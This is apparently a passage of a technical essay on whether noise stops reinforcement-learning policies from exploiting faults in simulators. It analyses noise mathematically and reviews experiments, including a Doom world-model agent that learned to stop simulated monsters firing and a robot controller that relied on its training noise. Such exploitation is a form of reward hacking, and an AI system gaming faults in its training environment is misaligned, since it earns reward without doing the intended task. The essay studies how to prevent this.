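Independent errors partly cancel out when an outcome depends on the total effect of many actions. The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of

σ/√n

A heavy object does this averaging physically, because its speed depends on the sum of the pushes on it. Suppose the 100-point exploit needs only the average of its ten actions to be within 0.02 of the target. With σ = 0.05, the average has a standard deviation of 0.016, so the exploit works 79% of the time.

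If the simulator draws one error at the start and adds it to every action in the episode, averaging doesn't help. But the ten actions now all land or all miss together, which makes a sequence of exact actions much easier than it was under per-step noise. With σ = 0.05 and w = 0.02, and a policy that doesn't correct its aim, the success rates are:

| Noise | All ten actions must be exact | Only their average must be exact |
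|---|---|---|
| Fresh error at every step | 0.0008% | 79% |
| One error for the whole episode | 31% | 31% |

The constant error would need a standard deviation of about 8w to bring the sequence of ten exact actions to the break-even point, ten times as much as per-step noise would need. A policy with memory can subtract a constant error, so even the 31% is probably too low.

Correlated noise lies between these extremes. It changes from step to step, but an error in one direction tends to be followed by another in the same direction. If the correlation between errors k steps apart is ρᵏ, the variance of their average is

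(σ²/n) × [ 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ ], summed over k = 1, …, n − 1

With ρ = 0.9 and ten actions, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.043, nearly as large as that of a single error, and the exploit that depends on the average works 36% of the time. Correlated noise also keeps changing, so the policy can't correct for it with a single measurement. But feedback has more time to correct errors that change slowly.

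In *Fade to...Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) measured how the correlation of noise affects how far it moves a simulated robot arm. They drove the arm with noise alone for 100 episodes of 50 steps and averaged the gripper's maximum distance from its starting point in each episode. The average was 24.5 centimetres for white noise, which is independent at every step, 47.0 for pink noise, which is moderately correlated, and 61.4 for red noise, which is strongly correlated. All three had the same variance at each step, but the red noise was far smoother, with a nineteenth of the jerk. López and Cruz study noise as a way of exploring, and no policy was correcting for it here. Environment noise with the same correlation would presumably push the arm just as far before any correction.

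Averaging may also explain why per-step noise often does little harm to ordinary behaviour. Maran and colleagues trained policies with three algorithms on a pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker, then added independent noise to the trained policies' actions. In seven of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, scores didn't drop much even when the standard deviation approached half the range of allowed actions. Maran and colleagues suggest that the effects of the noise don't accumulate over an episode, though feedback probably helped too. Because the policies were trained without this noise, the experiment shows that they were robust to it, but not whether training with it would have removed an exploit. An exploit that works through a sustained push could be just as robust.

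### Noise that the agent can shrink

Exploration noise also blurs the score while it lasts. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) study this smoothing, or mollification, in policy gradient methods, a family of learning algorithms that includes PPO. They show that the blurred score obeys the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out in a solid. The original score corresponds to the starting temperature, and the noise variance corresponds to time.

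Heat flow removes fine detail first. A ripple in the score with wavelength L shrinks by a factor of

exp(−2π²σ²/L²)

With σ = 0.05, a ripple that repeats every 0.08 units of action shrinks to less than 1/2000 of its height, while one that repeats every unit keeps 95% of its height.

But the agent can reverse this blurring by reducing its own randomness. The curvature at the top of a blurred peak is negative, so by the relation that Nachum and colleagues proved, reducing the variance raises the score. Wang and colleagues prove that if training settles on a strict local peak, the policy there has no randomness left, so a narrow exploit scores as high as it would without blurring.

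Environment noise, which the agent can't shrink, prevents this because the variances of independent errors add up:

total variance = exploration variance + environment variance

In the ten-action example, environment noise of 0.05 keeps the chance of success at 8 in a million or less, no matter how precisely the agent chooses its actions.

Wang and colleagues assume that the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, that the score is bounded, and that the algorithm has access to the exact value of each action. Their main result assumes the same spread in every direction of the action space, and they extend it to unequal spreads. The result applies to one state at a time. In a real network, changes that help in one state can hurt in another, so training might stop somewhere else.

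Their experiments show that blurring can help or harm. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand, with five runs at each of four levels of exploration noise. Training was stable when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.5. At 0.005 the score stayed too jagged for steady learning, and at 5 the blur was strong enough to remove the solution.

Wang and colleagues' other main example is a simulated drone with two propellers, which has to hover level. The propellers must push equally hard or the drone flips over, so the correct policy sits on a narrow spike in the score. They started training from the best possible policy, but the score collapsed after one round of learning and never recovered. The noise erased the correct behaviour just as it would have erased a brittle exploit, even though no simulator fault was involved.

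### Rewarding randomness

Some algorithms pay the agent to be unpredictable. Maximum-entropy learning maximises

expected score + α × total entropy of the actions

where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its actions and α sets the size of the bonus. If a policy chooses evenly from a range of width d, the entropy of that action is log d.

The entropy bonus also discourages precision, but a sufficiently valuable exploit can outweigh it, whereas environment noise makes the precision unattainable. In the ten-action example with w = 0.02, the exploiting policy has to keep each action inside a range of width 0.04, which gives an entropy of log 0.04 ≈ −3.2 per action, or −32 in total. Suppose honest play works with any action in a range of width 1, where the entropy is zero. Honest play then scores higher when 10 > 100 − 32α, or α > 2.8. If the exploit were worth 1,000 points, α would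 have to exceed 31, while the corresponding break-even noise rose only from 0.79w to 1.1w.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximum-entropy training guarantees a minimum score across a set of altered simulators. For discrete actions, this set is at least as large as the policy's total entropy. The guarantee applies to the original reward only if the agent trains on a more pessimistic version of it, based on the reward's logarithm and on how random the next state is. The theorem also requires positive rewards and dynamics with finite entropy. A fully deterministic simulator with continuous positions fails the second condition.

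The theorem doesn't guarantee that an exploiting policy will transfer. It covers only altered simulators that resemble the original, and by Eysenbach and Levine's measure a simulator is very different if it makes a previously likely event almost impossible. Repairing a fault does that, since the block that used to shoot across the table now stays put, so the repaired simulator would usually fall outside the guarantee.

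In their experiments, policies trained with a large entropy bonus coped well with moderate changes. On a peg-insertion task, they still succeeded when the hole was moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres to the worst position a search could find, while policies from standard training failed. With changed masses, maximum-entropy training was at least competitive with the method in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), which trains against worst-case disturbances. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), increasing the bonus at first made policies for two chaotic systems more robust to observation noise, but beyond a certain level, robustness kept improving in one system and got worse in the other.

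Eysenbach and Levine also show that a maximum-entropy policy can act more randomly in some places than in others. In a navigation task, it moved precisely past penalised areas and more randomly afterwards. Constant noise added to a standard policy sometimes carried it around a new obstacle, but also into the penalised areas. The maximum-entropy policy's flexibility helps when it solves a task as intended, but it also means that the policy could act precisely for the few steps an exploit requires and collect its entropy bonus during the rest of the episode.

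The bonus can also lead the agent away from honest behaviour that needs precision. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give a small example with actions between −1 and 1. In a good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point and any other action loses 20. In a bad state, every action loses 1 point. With α = 1, the bad state is worth −1 + log 2 ≈ −0.3 because the agent can act completely at random there. The good state is worth only 1 + log 0.2 ≈ −0.6. SAC, a maximum-entropy algorithm, learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one.

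Fixed action noise would be less misleading in this example. The good state stays better as long as the agent hits the range more than about 90% of the time, which holds for noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.06.

Zhang and colleagues prove that extra states can be added to any problem to make the bonus favour an arbitrary choice at a given point without changing which choice is truly best. They found a similar failure in a more realistic task, in which a simulated drone had to follow a path. SAC learned quickly with simplified drone dynamics but failed every time with realistic dynamics, although PPO could still learn the task.

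## The mathematics of observation noise and timing jitter: limits on fast feedback

Observation noise affects actions only through the policy's response to its readings, whereas action noise changes the command directly. A policy that responds strongly turns reading errors into large action errors, so training with observation noise favours weaker responses.

### How strongly to react to a noisy reading

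Suppose a policy has to hold an object at position zero. At each step

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where x is the position, u is the command and w is a random disturbance with variance v. (Action noise would have exactly the same effect as w here.) The policy sees x(t) + n(t), where n is the reading error, and pushes the object back by a fixed fraction k of what it sees:

u(t) = −k [x(t) + n(t)]

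Engineers call k the gain. Putting the command into the first equation gives

x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t) − k n(t) + w(t)

The middle term is the reading error after the policy has turned it into an action error. In the long run the variance of x, written V, stays the same from one step to the next. If the reading error also has variance v, then

V = (1 − k)² V + k² v + v

V = v (1 + k²) / (2k − k²)

Without reading error, the k² in the numerator disappears and the best gain is 1. The policy cancels the whole deviation at once, and only the latest disturbance remains, so V = v. With reading error, a gain of 1 gives V = 2v. V is smallest when k² + k − 1 = 0, which gives k ≈ 0.62 and V ≈ 1.62v.

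If the reading error has r times the variance of the disturbance, the best gain solves rk² + k − 1 = 0, and the variance at that gain is v/k:

| Reading-error variance ÷ disturbance variance | Best gain | V at the best gain | V at a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | v | v |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.21v | 1.25v |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.62v | 2v |
| 4 | 0.39 | 2.56v | 5v |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10.5v | 101v |

The best gain depends only on the ratio of the reading noise variance to the action noise variance. Adding action noise without changing the reading noise lowers this ratio and raises the best gain back towards 1. More action noise therefore favours faster feedback, while more reading noise favours slower feedback.

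Suppose a simulator fault gives reward only while the object is within 0.02 of zero, and the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.01. With perfect readings, the policy keeps the object in this window 95% of the time. With a reading error of 0.05, that falls to about 30% if the policy keeps its gain at 1. Lowering the gain to 0.18 raises it to 60%, even though the reading error is two and a half times the half-width of the window.

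When the reading error is large, the standard deviation of x is roughly the square root of the product of the disturbance's and the reading error's standard deviations. Making the position ten times less accurate therefore takes a hundred times as much reading noise. If there is no disturbance, the policy can lower its gain almost to zero and lose nothing, much like one that performs a memorised sequence of commands. Observation noise matters only when the policy has something unpredictable to correct, which action noise can supply.

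### What memory changes

A policy with memory can combine its new reading with older ones. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which predicts the current state from the previous estimate and the last command, then moves the prediction a fraction of the way towards the new reading. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, cite a result for the same one-dimensional model without control. When the disturbance and the reading error have equal variance, this fraction settles at the golden section, about 0.62.

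That is also the best gain for the policy without memory. After each command, the filter's estimate of the object's position is zero, because the policy has just cancelled the whole estimated deviation. The next estimate is therefore 0.62 times the new reading. The old readings add no further information, so in this example a filter doesn't improve on a well-chosen gain.

Memory does help when the policy can't correct a deviation immediately, for example because large commands are penalised or arrive late, or when the sensors don't measure part of the state, often velocity. Suppose a policy estimates a joint's velocity from two position readings 20 milliseconds apart, each with an error of 0.01 radians. The estimate is then wrong by about 0.7 radians per second. Taking the readings 200 milliseconds apart reduces the error to about 0.07 radians per second, but the result is the average velocity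 over that period, which is about 100 milliseconds out of date.

Any filter has to compromise between responding quickly and rejecting noise. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give measurement noise as the reason not to make an estimator very fast, and noise in the machine itself as the reason to keep its estimate good. Observation noise should therefore disrupt an exploit that depends on quick corrections to a velocity more than one that depends on slow corrections to a position, even if the policy has a good memory.

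### Timing errors and fast movements

A late command does little harm if the command is hardly changing. For a movement that repeats f times a second, an error of s seconds is a phase error of

2πfs

in radians, so the same delay matters ten times as much at 10 swings a second as at one.

Now let the timing error vary at random. If a command that should follow sin(2πft) takes effect with a timing error J, the result is

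sin(2πft + 2πfJ) = sin(2πft) cos(2πfJ) + cos(2πft) sin(2πfJ)

Early and late errors are equally likely, so the second term averages zero. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the average of cos(2πfJ) is

exp(−(2πfs)²/2)

This is the fraction of the intended movement that survives in step with the clock, known as the coherent part. Löhning and Fettweis, in *The Effects of Aperture Jitter and Clock Jitter in Wideband ADCs*, use the same expression for chips that digitise radio signals. With 10 milliseconds of jitter:

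| Movement | Phase error (one standard deviation) | Coherent part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 0.06 radians | 0.998 |
| 10 Hz | 0.63 radians | 0.82 |
| 40 Hz | 2.5 radians | 0.04 |

Jitter of this size barely affects a walking rhythm but destroys a 40 Hz vibration. A policy that acts 50 times a second can't command an oscillation above 25 Hz, so the last row applies only to faster controllers.

Alegria and Serra, in *Gaussian Jitter Induced Bias of Sine Wave Amplitude Estimation*, simulated taking 10,000 samples of a 5-volt, 100-kilohertz electrical signal with 0.8 microseconds of jitter. The sine wave that best fitted the samples had an amplitude of 4.425 volts, compared with the 4.41 volts given by the formula. The loss depends only on the product of frequency and jitter, so an 8 Hz movement with 10 milliseconds of jitter would lose the same share of its amplitude.

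At 10 Hz the coherent part has 0.82² ≈ 67% of the movement's power, and the other 33% becomes irregular motion. Löhning and Fettweis show that when the timing errors are independent and small compared with the period, this scattered power spreads evenly over all frequencies. Jitter should therefore disrupt an exploit that has to stay in step with something, such as a series of well-timed impacts. But a speed exploit like the simulated fish's flutter, where any fast motion produces thrust, could still gain thrust from the scattered part.

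Löhning and Fettweis also analyse timing errors that accumulate. This happens in control when step lengths vary and the policy has no other clock. If each step is off by a random 1 millisecond, the total error is about 10 milliseconds after 100 steps and about 40 after 1,600. By then, a memorised 10 Hz rhythm would have lost nearly all of its coherent part. A policy that uses sensor feedback could correct its timing, so variable step lengths mainly disrupt exploits that run from memory.

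Some exploits need only one well-timed command. If that command has to arrive within 2 milliseconds of the right instant, 10 milliseconds of jitter reduces the success rate to 16%. The calculation is the same as for an exploit that tolerates only small errors in the size of an action.

### Constant delay and random delay

A policy can compensate fully for a constant delay, but only for the average of a varying one. Suppose an object moves at half a metre a second and the arm always responds 20 milliseconds late. The policy can aim 10 millimetres ahead and hit the object exactly. If the delay is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 milliseconds, the best aim is still 10 millimetres ahead, but the arm's error now has a standard deviation of about 6 millimetres.

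Feedback makes constant delay more dangerous for a policy without memory. Suppose each command in the one-dimensional example takes effect one step late and the readings are perfect. A gain of 1, which was ideal before, now makes the policy correct every deviation twice, because it sees the old deviation again before its first correction arrives. The object swings back and forth, and the disturbances make the swings grow without limit. The best gain without memory is about 0.46, which gives V ≈ 2.4v. A policy that remembers its last command can instead use

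u(t) = −[x(t) + u(t−1)]

which cancels the deviation it expects to find when the command arrives. This gives V = 2v, and a delay of d steps gives (d + 1)v. The only loss comes from disturbances that arrive too late for the command to allow for them. In a simulator with no disturbances, constant delay would cost such a policy nothing after the first few steps, and a brittle exploit could survive intact.

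This works for almost any task, not only for linear ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, set out the standard construction. With a delay of Δ steps, the policy receives the last state it observed together with every command it has sent since:

( s(t−Δ), a(t−Δ), …, a(t−1) )

This list contains everything the policy needs to work out the probabilities of the present state. The delayed task therefore becomes an ordinary one with a larger input, and the best policy for the ordinary task is also the best for the delayed one. The same construction appears in *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026), for tasks with a finite number of states. However, with ten possible commands and a delay of three steps, each state becomes 1,000 different inputs, which can make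 learning very slow. Constant delay may thus stop an agent from finding an exploit within its training budget, even though the exploit would still increase its reward.

A policy can also treat random delay in its readings as constant delay, provided that the delay has an upper limit. Lee and colleagues make the policy wait until each reading reaches the maximum age before using it, so the delay is always the same and the standard construction applies. They tested this on simulated robots in MuJoCo with random delays of up to 5, 10 or 20 steps, and the policies scored almost the same as with a constant delay at the maximum. SAC with no allowance for delay did about as badly as acting at random.

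Waiting works for readings because they arrive before the policy decides, but the delay on a command comes after the decision. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025) point out in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* that an agent can't observe this delay when it chooses an action, because the cause may not have happened yet. A buffer on the robot could hold each command until the maximum delay had passed, so the agent would know exactly when its actions take effect. But if the training environment applies the jitter after the buffer, the policy can't remove it.

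Wikman and colleagues compensate for varying delays by having the agent send a table of commands, with one row for each possible arrival time. A layer at the robot picks the row once the delay is known. Their method estimates which earlier commands are taking effect, and it works best when successive delays are similar. So jitter protects best against exploits that depend on precise timing if it acts on the command, changes independently at every step, and the policy cannot make its command depend on the arrival time.

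### Doyle's objection

Noise does not always push policies towards behaviour that tolerates error, as the control theorist John Doyle proved in 1978. His example is an LQG problem, in which the motion is linear, the objective is quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. The best controller for such a problem estimates the state with a Kalman filter and issues a command that is a fixed multiple of the estimate. Doyle showed that this controller can have an arbitrarily small stability margin, so that a tiny change in the machine makes the feedback loop unstable.

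The machine in his example has two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

The controller sees only x₁, with noise. The disturbance w acts on both states, and both run away if the controller does nothing. The number m is the strength of the motor, which the designer assumes to be exactly 1. With a cost of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² and a disturbance W times as strong as the reading noise, the loop can be stable only if

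m < 1 + 1/(FG), where F = 2 + √(4 + q) and G = 2 + √(4 + W)

As q or W grows, the limit approaches 1. The controller is still optimal for its noise, but it fails if the motor is slightly stronger than expected.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, worked through a version with 0.1-second steps and q and W both set to 1,000. The optimal controller tolerated motor strengths from 0.9802 to 1.0007 and a phase error of up to 0.07 degrees. At 1 Hz, a delay of 0.2 milliseconds would produce that much phase error.

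Venkataraman and Seiler then tested whether learning also produces a fragile policy. Starting from 30,000 random policies, they improved each one in 100 steps. The best had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and tolerated motor strengths from 0.963 to 1.011, a range hardly better than the optimal policy's. They calculated the expected cost exactly instead of estimating it from trials, so limited data can't explain the fragility.

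This happens because ordinary noise comes from outside the loop and has the same size whatever the policy does, whereas a motor that is 1% too strong produces an error proportional to the command, which changes the next reading and therefore the next command. Training with only ordinary noise doesn't reward a policy for tolerating this second kind of error. More outside noise can even make matters worse, as in this example, where the margins shrank as the disturbance grew. When Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the commands by a random factor, drawn afresh for each round of data collection, the margins widened, but the control cost also rose. The widest range of factors was 0.6 to 1.4. The same trade-off appeared in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft.

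Doyle's example is unusually delicate. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) presents a similar design and says that it has little chance of working on a real system, but that not all systems are like this. Still, Doyle's proof rules out any general guarantee of robustness. A policy can be optimal under realistic noise, exploit no fault in the simulator, and still depend on the simulated motor being exactly right.

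### Noise at the plant's input

Within a year, Doyle and Stein (1979) described a remedy in *Robustness with observers*. It adjusts a controller that relies on an estimator until its stability margins approach those of a controller that measures the whole state. The designer tunes the Kalman filter as if extra random noise entered at the plant's input, where the command reaches the machine, even if the real machine has no such noise.

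This seems to contradict the finding that more noise shrank the margins, but the noise enters in a different place. In Doyle's example w pushes both states, while the command pushes only the second. If w acts on the second state alone, the same calculation gives very different results. The table shows the motor strengths for which the loop is stable when q = 1:

| Disturbance strength W | Disturbance acts on both states | Disturbance acts only where the command does |
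|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 0.91 to 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.91 to 1.02 | 0.77 to 1.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 to 1.0002 | 0.52 to 6.05 |

The effect of noise depends on where it enters as well as how strong it is. A controller that sees both states perfectly is stable for any motor strength above 0.47. Noise at the input brings the controller with one sensor close to that range, while equally strong noise on both states removes nearly all of its upper margin.

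Action noise enters at the plant's input. In an LQG problem, noise changes how quickly the filter follows the sensors but not how the controller uses the estimate. Training a policy with enough memory under per-step action noise should therefore lead to the same controller as Doyle and Stein's procedure. Random shoves to a robot's body, or noise on an object's position, may enter elsewhere and not have this effect.

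In Doyle's example, more reading noise works against the recovery, because W measures the disturbance relative to that noise. In the one-dimensional example, reading noise made the loop more tolerant by lowering the gain k from 1 to 0.62. That loop is stable as long as mk is below 2, so the lower gain raises the limit on motor strength m from 2 to 3.2. The examples differ because Doyle's machine is unstable without control, and a controller that reacts too slowly can't stabilise it.

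According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Loop Transfer Recovery*, the recovery requires a machine with as many commands as sensor readings and no unstable zeros. An unstable zero often means that the machine first moves the wrong way. For example, a cart balancing a pole has to roll left a little before it can go right. Many robots fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and contact with the ground makes their motion far from linear, so the theory is only a guide for them.

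Full recovery isn't desirable in practice either. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (Mahinzaeim and Mehran, 2025) explains that noise prevents any real system from maintaining the high-frequency response it requires. Engineers usually settle for partial recovery, which makes the controller less sensitive to sensor noise but also less accurate at low frequencies. A policy trained with strong action noise and clean readings would have the same weakness as full recovery, since nothing in its training would discourage very fast feedback.

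## Experiments that vary the noise in a flawed simulator

The calculations predict which exploits should no longer increase reward once noise is added, but they leave out most of what happens in a real training run. A direct test would take a simulator with a known fault, train many policies at several levels of action noise, and count how many still use the fault when the noise is turned off. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The nearest studies changed several kinds of noise together or put the noise somewhere other than the agent's actions, except for one that varied action noise alone but examined a loophole in the reward instead of a fault in the physics.

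### Three noise levels on a small robot

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) is the oldest of these studies and one of the most relevant. It used evolutionary search to design small neural networks that steered a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. The simulator advanced in steps of a tenth of a second and was built from measurements of the real robot, including how much its sensor readings and wheel speeds varied at a given setting.

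The networks evolved for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimetre square arena without hitting the walls or four cylinders. In the other, it had to drive to a desk lamp at the far end of a longer arena. For each task, Jakobi and colleagues ran the search five times with no noise, five times with the measured amount, and five times with twice the measured standard deviation. They then watched the 30 resulting networks in simulation and on the real robot. Each network got two marks out of 10, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched. The averages were:

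| Task | Noise in the simulator | Behaviour in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking the light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking the light | Measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking the light | Doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise came first on both marks in both tasks, but five runs per group is a small sample. A rank test comparing the match scores for measured noise and no noise gives a p-value of about 0.1 in each task, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. A single controller can also shift a group's average. Leaving out one light seeker that failed badly on the robot raises the average match score for doubled noise from 5.4 to 6.25.

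The scoring is a bigger problem. The researchers scored behaviour by eye and don't report hiding the noise level from whoever did the scoring. The match score also partly measures whether the simulated robot wobbled as much as the real one. Networks that evolved without noise generally moved more erratically on the robot than in simulation, and those that evolved with doubled noise often moved less erratically. One light seeker from the doubled-noise group got 8 for behaviour but only 6 for match, and the only reported difference was that the real robot was less noisy. Measured noise would therefore score well on match even if noise had no effect on what the networks learned.

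Sensor noise and motor noise also rose and fell together, so the experiment can't separate observation noise from action noise.

### The ninety-degree turn

One obstacle-avoiding controller that evolved without noise always turned exactly ninety degrees, so it went round the simulated room indefinitely. It couldn't sense obstacles on one side, but it didn't need to as long as its turns were exact. The real robot never responds in quite the same way twice, so its turns were never exactly ninety degrees. It couldn't settle into the circuit and ended up hitting things on its blind side.

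This was a brittle exploit. Jakobi and colleagues didn't count how often such exploits evolved, but they labelled each controller's general strategy. Three of the five obstacle avoiders that evolved without noise were "one way turners", compared with none of the five with measured noise and two of the five with doubled noise. A one way turner didn't necessarily need exact turns, and the samples are too small to support much of a conclusion.

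The error in this case was the missing noise. Real turns vary and the simulated ones didn't, so adding the measured noise corrected the simulator. Supporting the hypothesis requires showing that noise also removes exploits of unrelated faults, such as a bad contact calculation. Jakobi and colleagues' simulator left out the exact shape of the sensor noise and the differences between individual sensors, and they thought that noise might mask such omissions. They describe their support for the idea as inconclusive.

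Noise-free evolution also tended to produce brittle "hit or miss" strategies, which scored either very well or very badly depending on where the robot started. Each evaluation averaged only two trials, so a network could do well by luck. Noise made the misses more common, but when the noise was doubled, luck mattered again because the same network could get very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations.

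### A controller that needed the noise

The light seeker that failed so badly had evolved with doubled noise. In simulation, its path to the lamp was nearly optimal, though rather jittery. On the real robot, it twitched from side to side, moved slowly towards the lamp and sometimes backed away into the rear wall. Its match score of 2 was the lowest of all 30.

The network used one light sensor on each side of the robot, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors received only a little light. The network sorted readings into bands, and both readings fell into the lowest band, which produced no forward drive, so the robot stalled. In the simulator, the doubled noise repeatedly pushed readings out of the lowest band, and the robot moved forward when both readings left it at the same time.

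An invented example shows how sharply this depends on the noise level. Suppose each reading sits below the edge of the next band by twice the standard deviation of the measured noise, and the two sensors' errors are independent. With measured noise, both readings cross the edge together in about 1 step in 1,900, or once every three minutes. With doubled noise, the edge is one standard deviation away, and this happens in about 1 step in 40, or once every four seconds. A trial lasted 20 seconds, so the robot would get about five pushes per trial in the noisy simulator and usually none on the floor.

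In effect, the noise had created a new exploit. More noise would not have removed it. Testing the network in the simulator where it evolved would not have revealed the exploit, but running the same network with less noise would have.

### Varying the noise between trials

Two years later, Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed varying the strength of the noise from trial to trial. Noise of constant strength is as dependable as any other feature of the simulated world, so controllers can evolve to use it. If the strength varies, a controller that needs strong noise fails in the quiet trials, and its average score drops. The noise still changes at every step, but its strength is drawn once per trial.

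Jakobi extended this to the whole simulator. The designer lists the interactions that the behaviour ought to depend on, such as how the wheels respond to commands, and varies them slightly between trials so that controllers learn to tolerate modelling errors. The designer varies everything else so much that the only practical strategy is to ignore it. If this works, even a very crude simulator should produce controllers that transfer to reality.

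Jakobi tried this on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the corridor, and the robot had to remember which side and turn that way at the junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and didn't include a junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program rotated it ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of a second one. A real robot at that point would have the first corridor behind it, but the simulated robot had a solid wall there. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them very high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also added an error of up to 1 centimetre per second to the wheel speeds, constant within each trial, which made the robot veer.

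A typical network from this simulator completed the task in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated corridors were all at least 13 centimetres wide.

In a second, harder test, a robot with a camera, suspended from a gantry, had to move to a white triangle and ignore a white square while lamps overhead flashed at different rates. The simulator kept the brightness of the black walls between 0 and 13 and that of the white shapes at 14 or 15, without modelling the lighting, and changed how values varied within those ranges from trial to trial. The evolved network succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers evolved on the gantry itself had been about 80% reliable in favourable lighting and had failed completely under the flashing lamps.

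These are good transfer results, but they don't isolate the effect of the variation. Jakobi didn't evolve comparison networks in the same simulators without the variation, and each success rate comes from a single network tested many times. The older gantry controllers aren't a fair comparison because they had a different network design, which repeatedly failed to produce a reliable controller when he tried it in the randomised simulator. He also didn't establish that the simulators contained an exploit that evolution would otherwise have found.

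### Choosing the noise by hand

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) object that Jakobi gave no general method for deciding what to randomise or how. They say the technique often takes many experiments and much fine-tuning of the simulator, work that automatic optimisation is supposed to avoid. For legged robots in particular, they find it hard to know how to add the noise.

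I think of the wall behind the robot in the T-maze as the clearest example.

Jakobi could randomise the simulated wall's readings only because he knew the wall was wrong, and he concedes that such features can be subtle and hard to spot. This weakens the case for noise as a remedy for unnoticed exploits. Somebody can add plain action noise without a list of the simulator's faults, but they still have to choose its strength without knowing how much noise the exploit can withstand.

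Mouret and colleagues studied a four-legged robot whose eight joints all swung back and forth at a fixed rate. Two numbers set the midpoint and size of the swings. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in 10 seconds in simulation but only 411 on the real robot. With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map the scores, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits scored well in simulation and very badly in reality, mostly because the simulator handled slipping and contact poorly. Mouret and colleagues describe this corner as a zone of high scores, not an isolated spike, so small random changes to the two numbers would probably have left much of its advantage intact.

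Their alternative is to learn where the simulator is wrong. They use about ten tests on the real robot to train a simple predictor of the mismatch between simulated and real motion, then search for gaits with a high score and a small predicted mismatch. These gaits travelled farther on the real robot than those from any other method in the comparison, but none of those other methods used noise.

### Noise in a learned copy of Doom

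In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a simulator that was itself a neural network. In the task, taken from the video game Doom, the agent moves left and right to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The agent then trained entirely on these predictions.

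In early experiments, the agent learned two tricks that do not exist in the real game. It could move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the tricks harder to use by making the predictions more random. The predicting network gives several possibilities for what comes next, with a probability for each, and the program draws one. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the odds. In the usual formula, a possibility with probability p gets a weight proportional to

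p^(1/τ)

so a temperature below 1 favours whatever is likeliest, and a temperature above 1 gives unlikely events a better chance. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested them over 100 episodes of the real game. The figures after ± are standard deviations:

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
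| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

This noise is in the simulator's dynamics. The simulator receives the agent's actions unchanged, and the randomness affects how the simulated world, including the monsters, responds. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the work, also describes the temperature as a parameter of the learned model.

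The table is weaker evidence than it first appears. At the lowest temperatures, the agent survived nearly every simulated episode but did slightly worse in the real game than an agent moving at random, which scored 210. At a temperature of 0.10, though, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The reason may be how the formula treats unlikely events. If firing had a 10% chance and holding fire a 90% chance, a temperature of 0.10 would cut the chance of firing to about 1 in 3.5 billion. The agent had nothing to dodge, so it didn't learn to dodge, which explains its poor score in the real game without any exploit. The scores at 0.50 are so similar that the same thing probably happened there. Raising the temperature from these levels repaired the simulator rather than making a fault harder to exploit.

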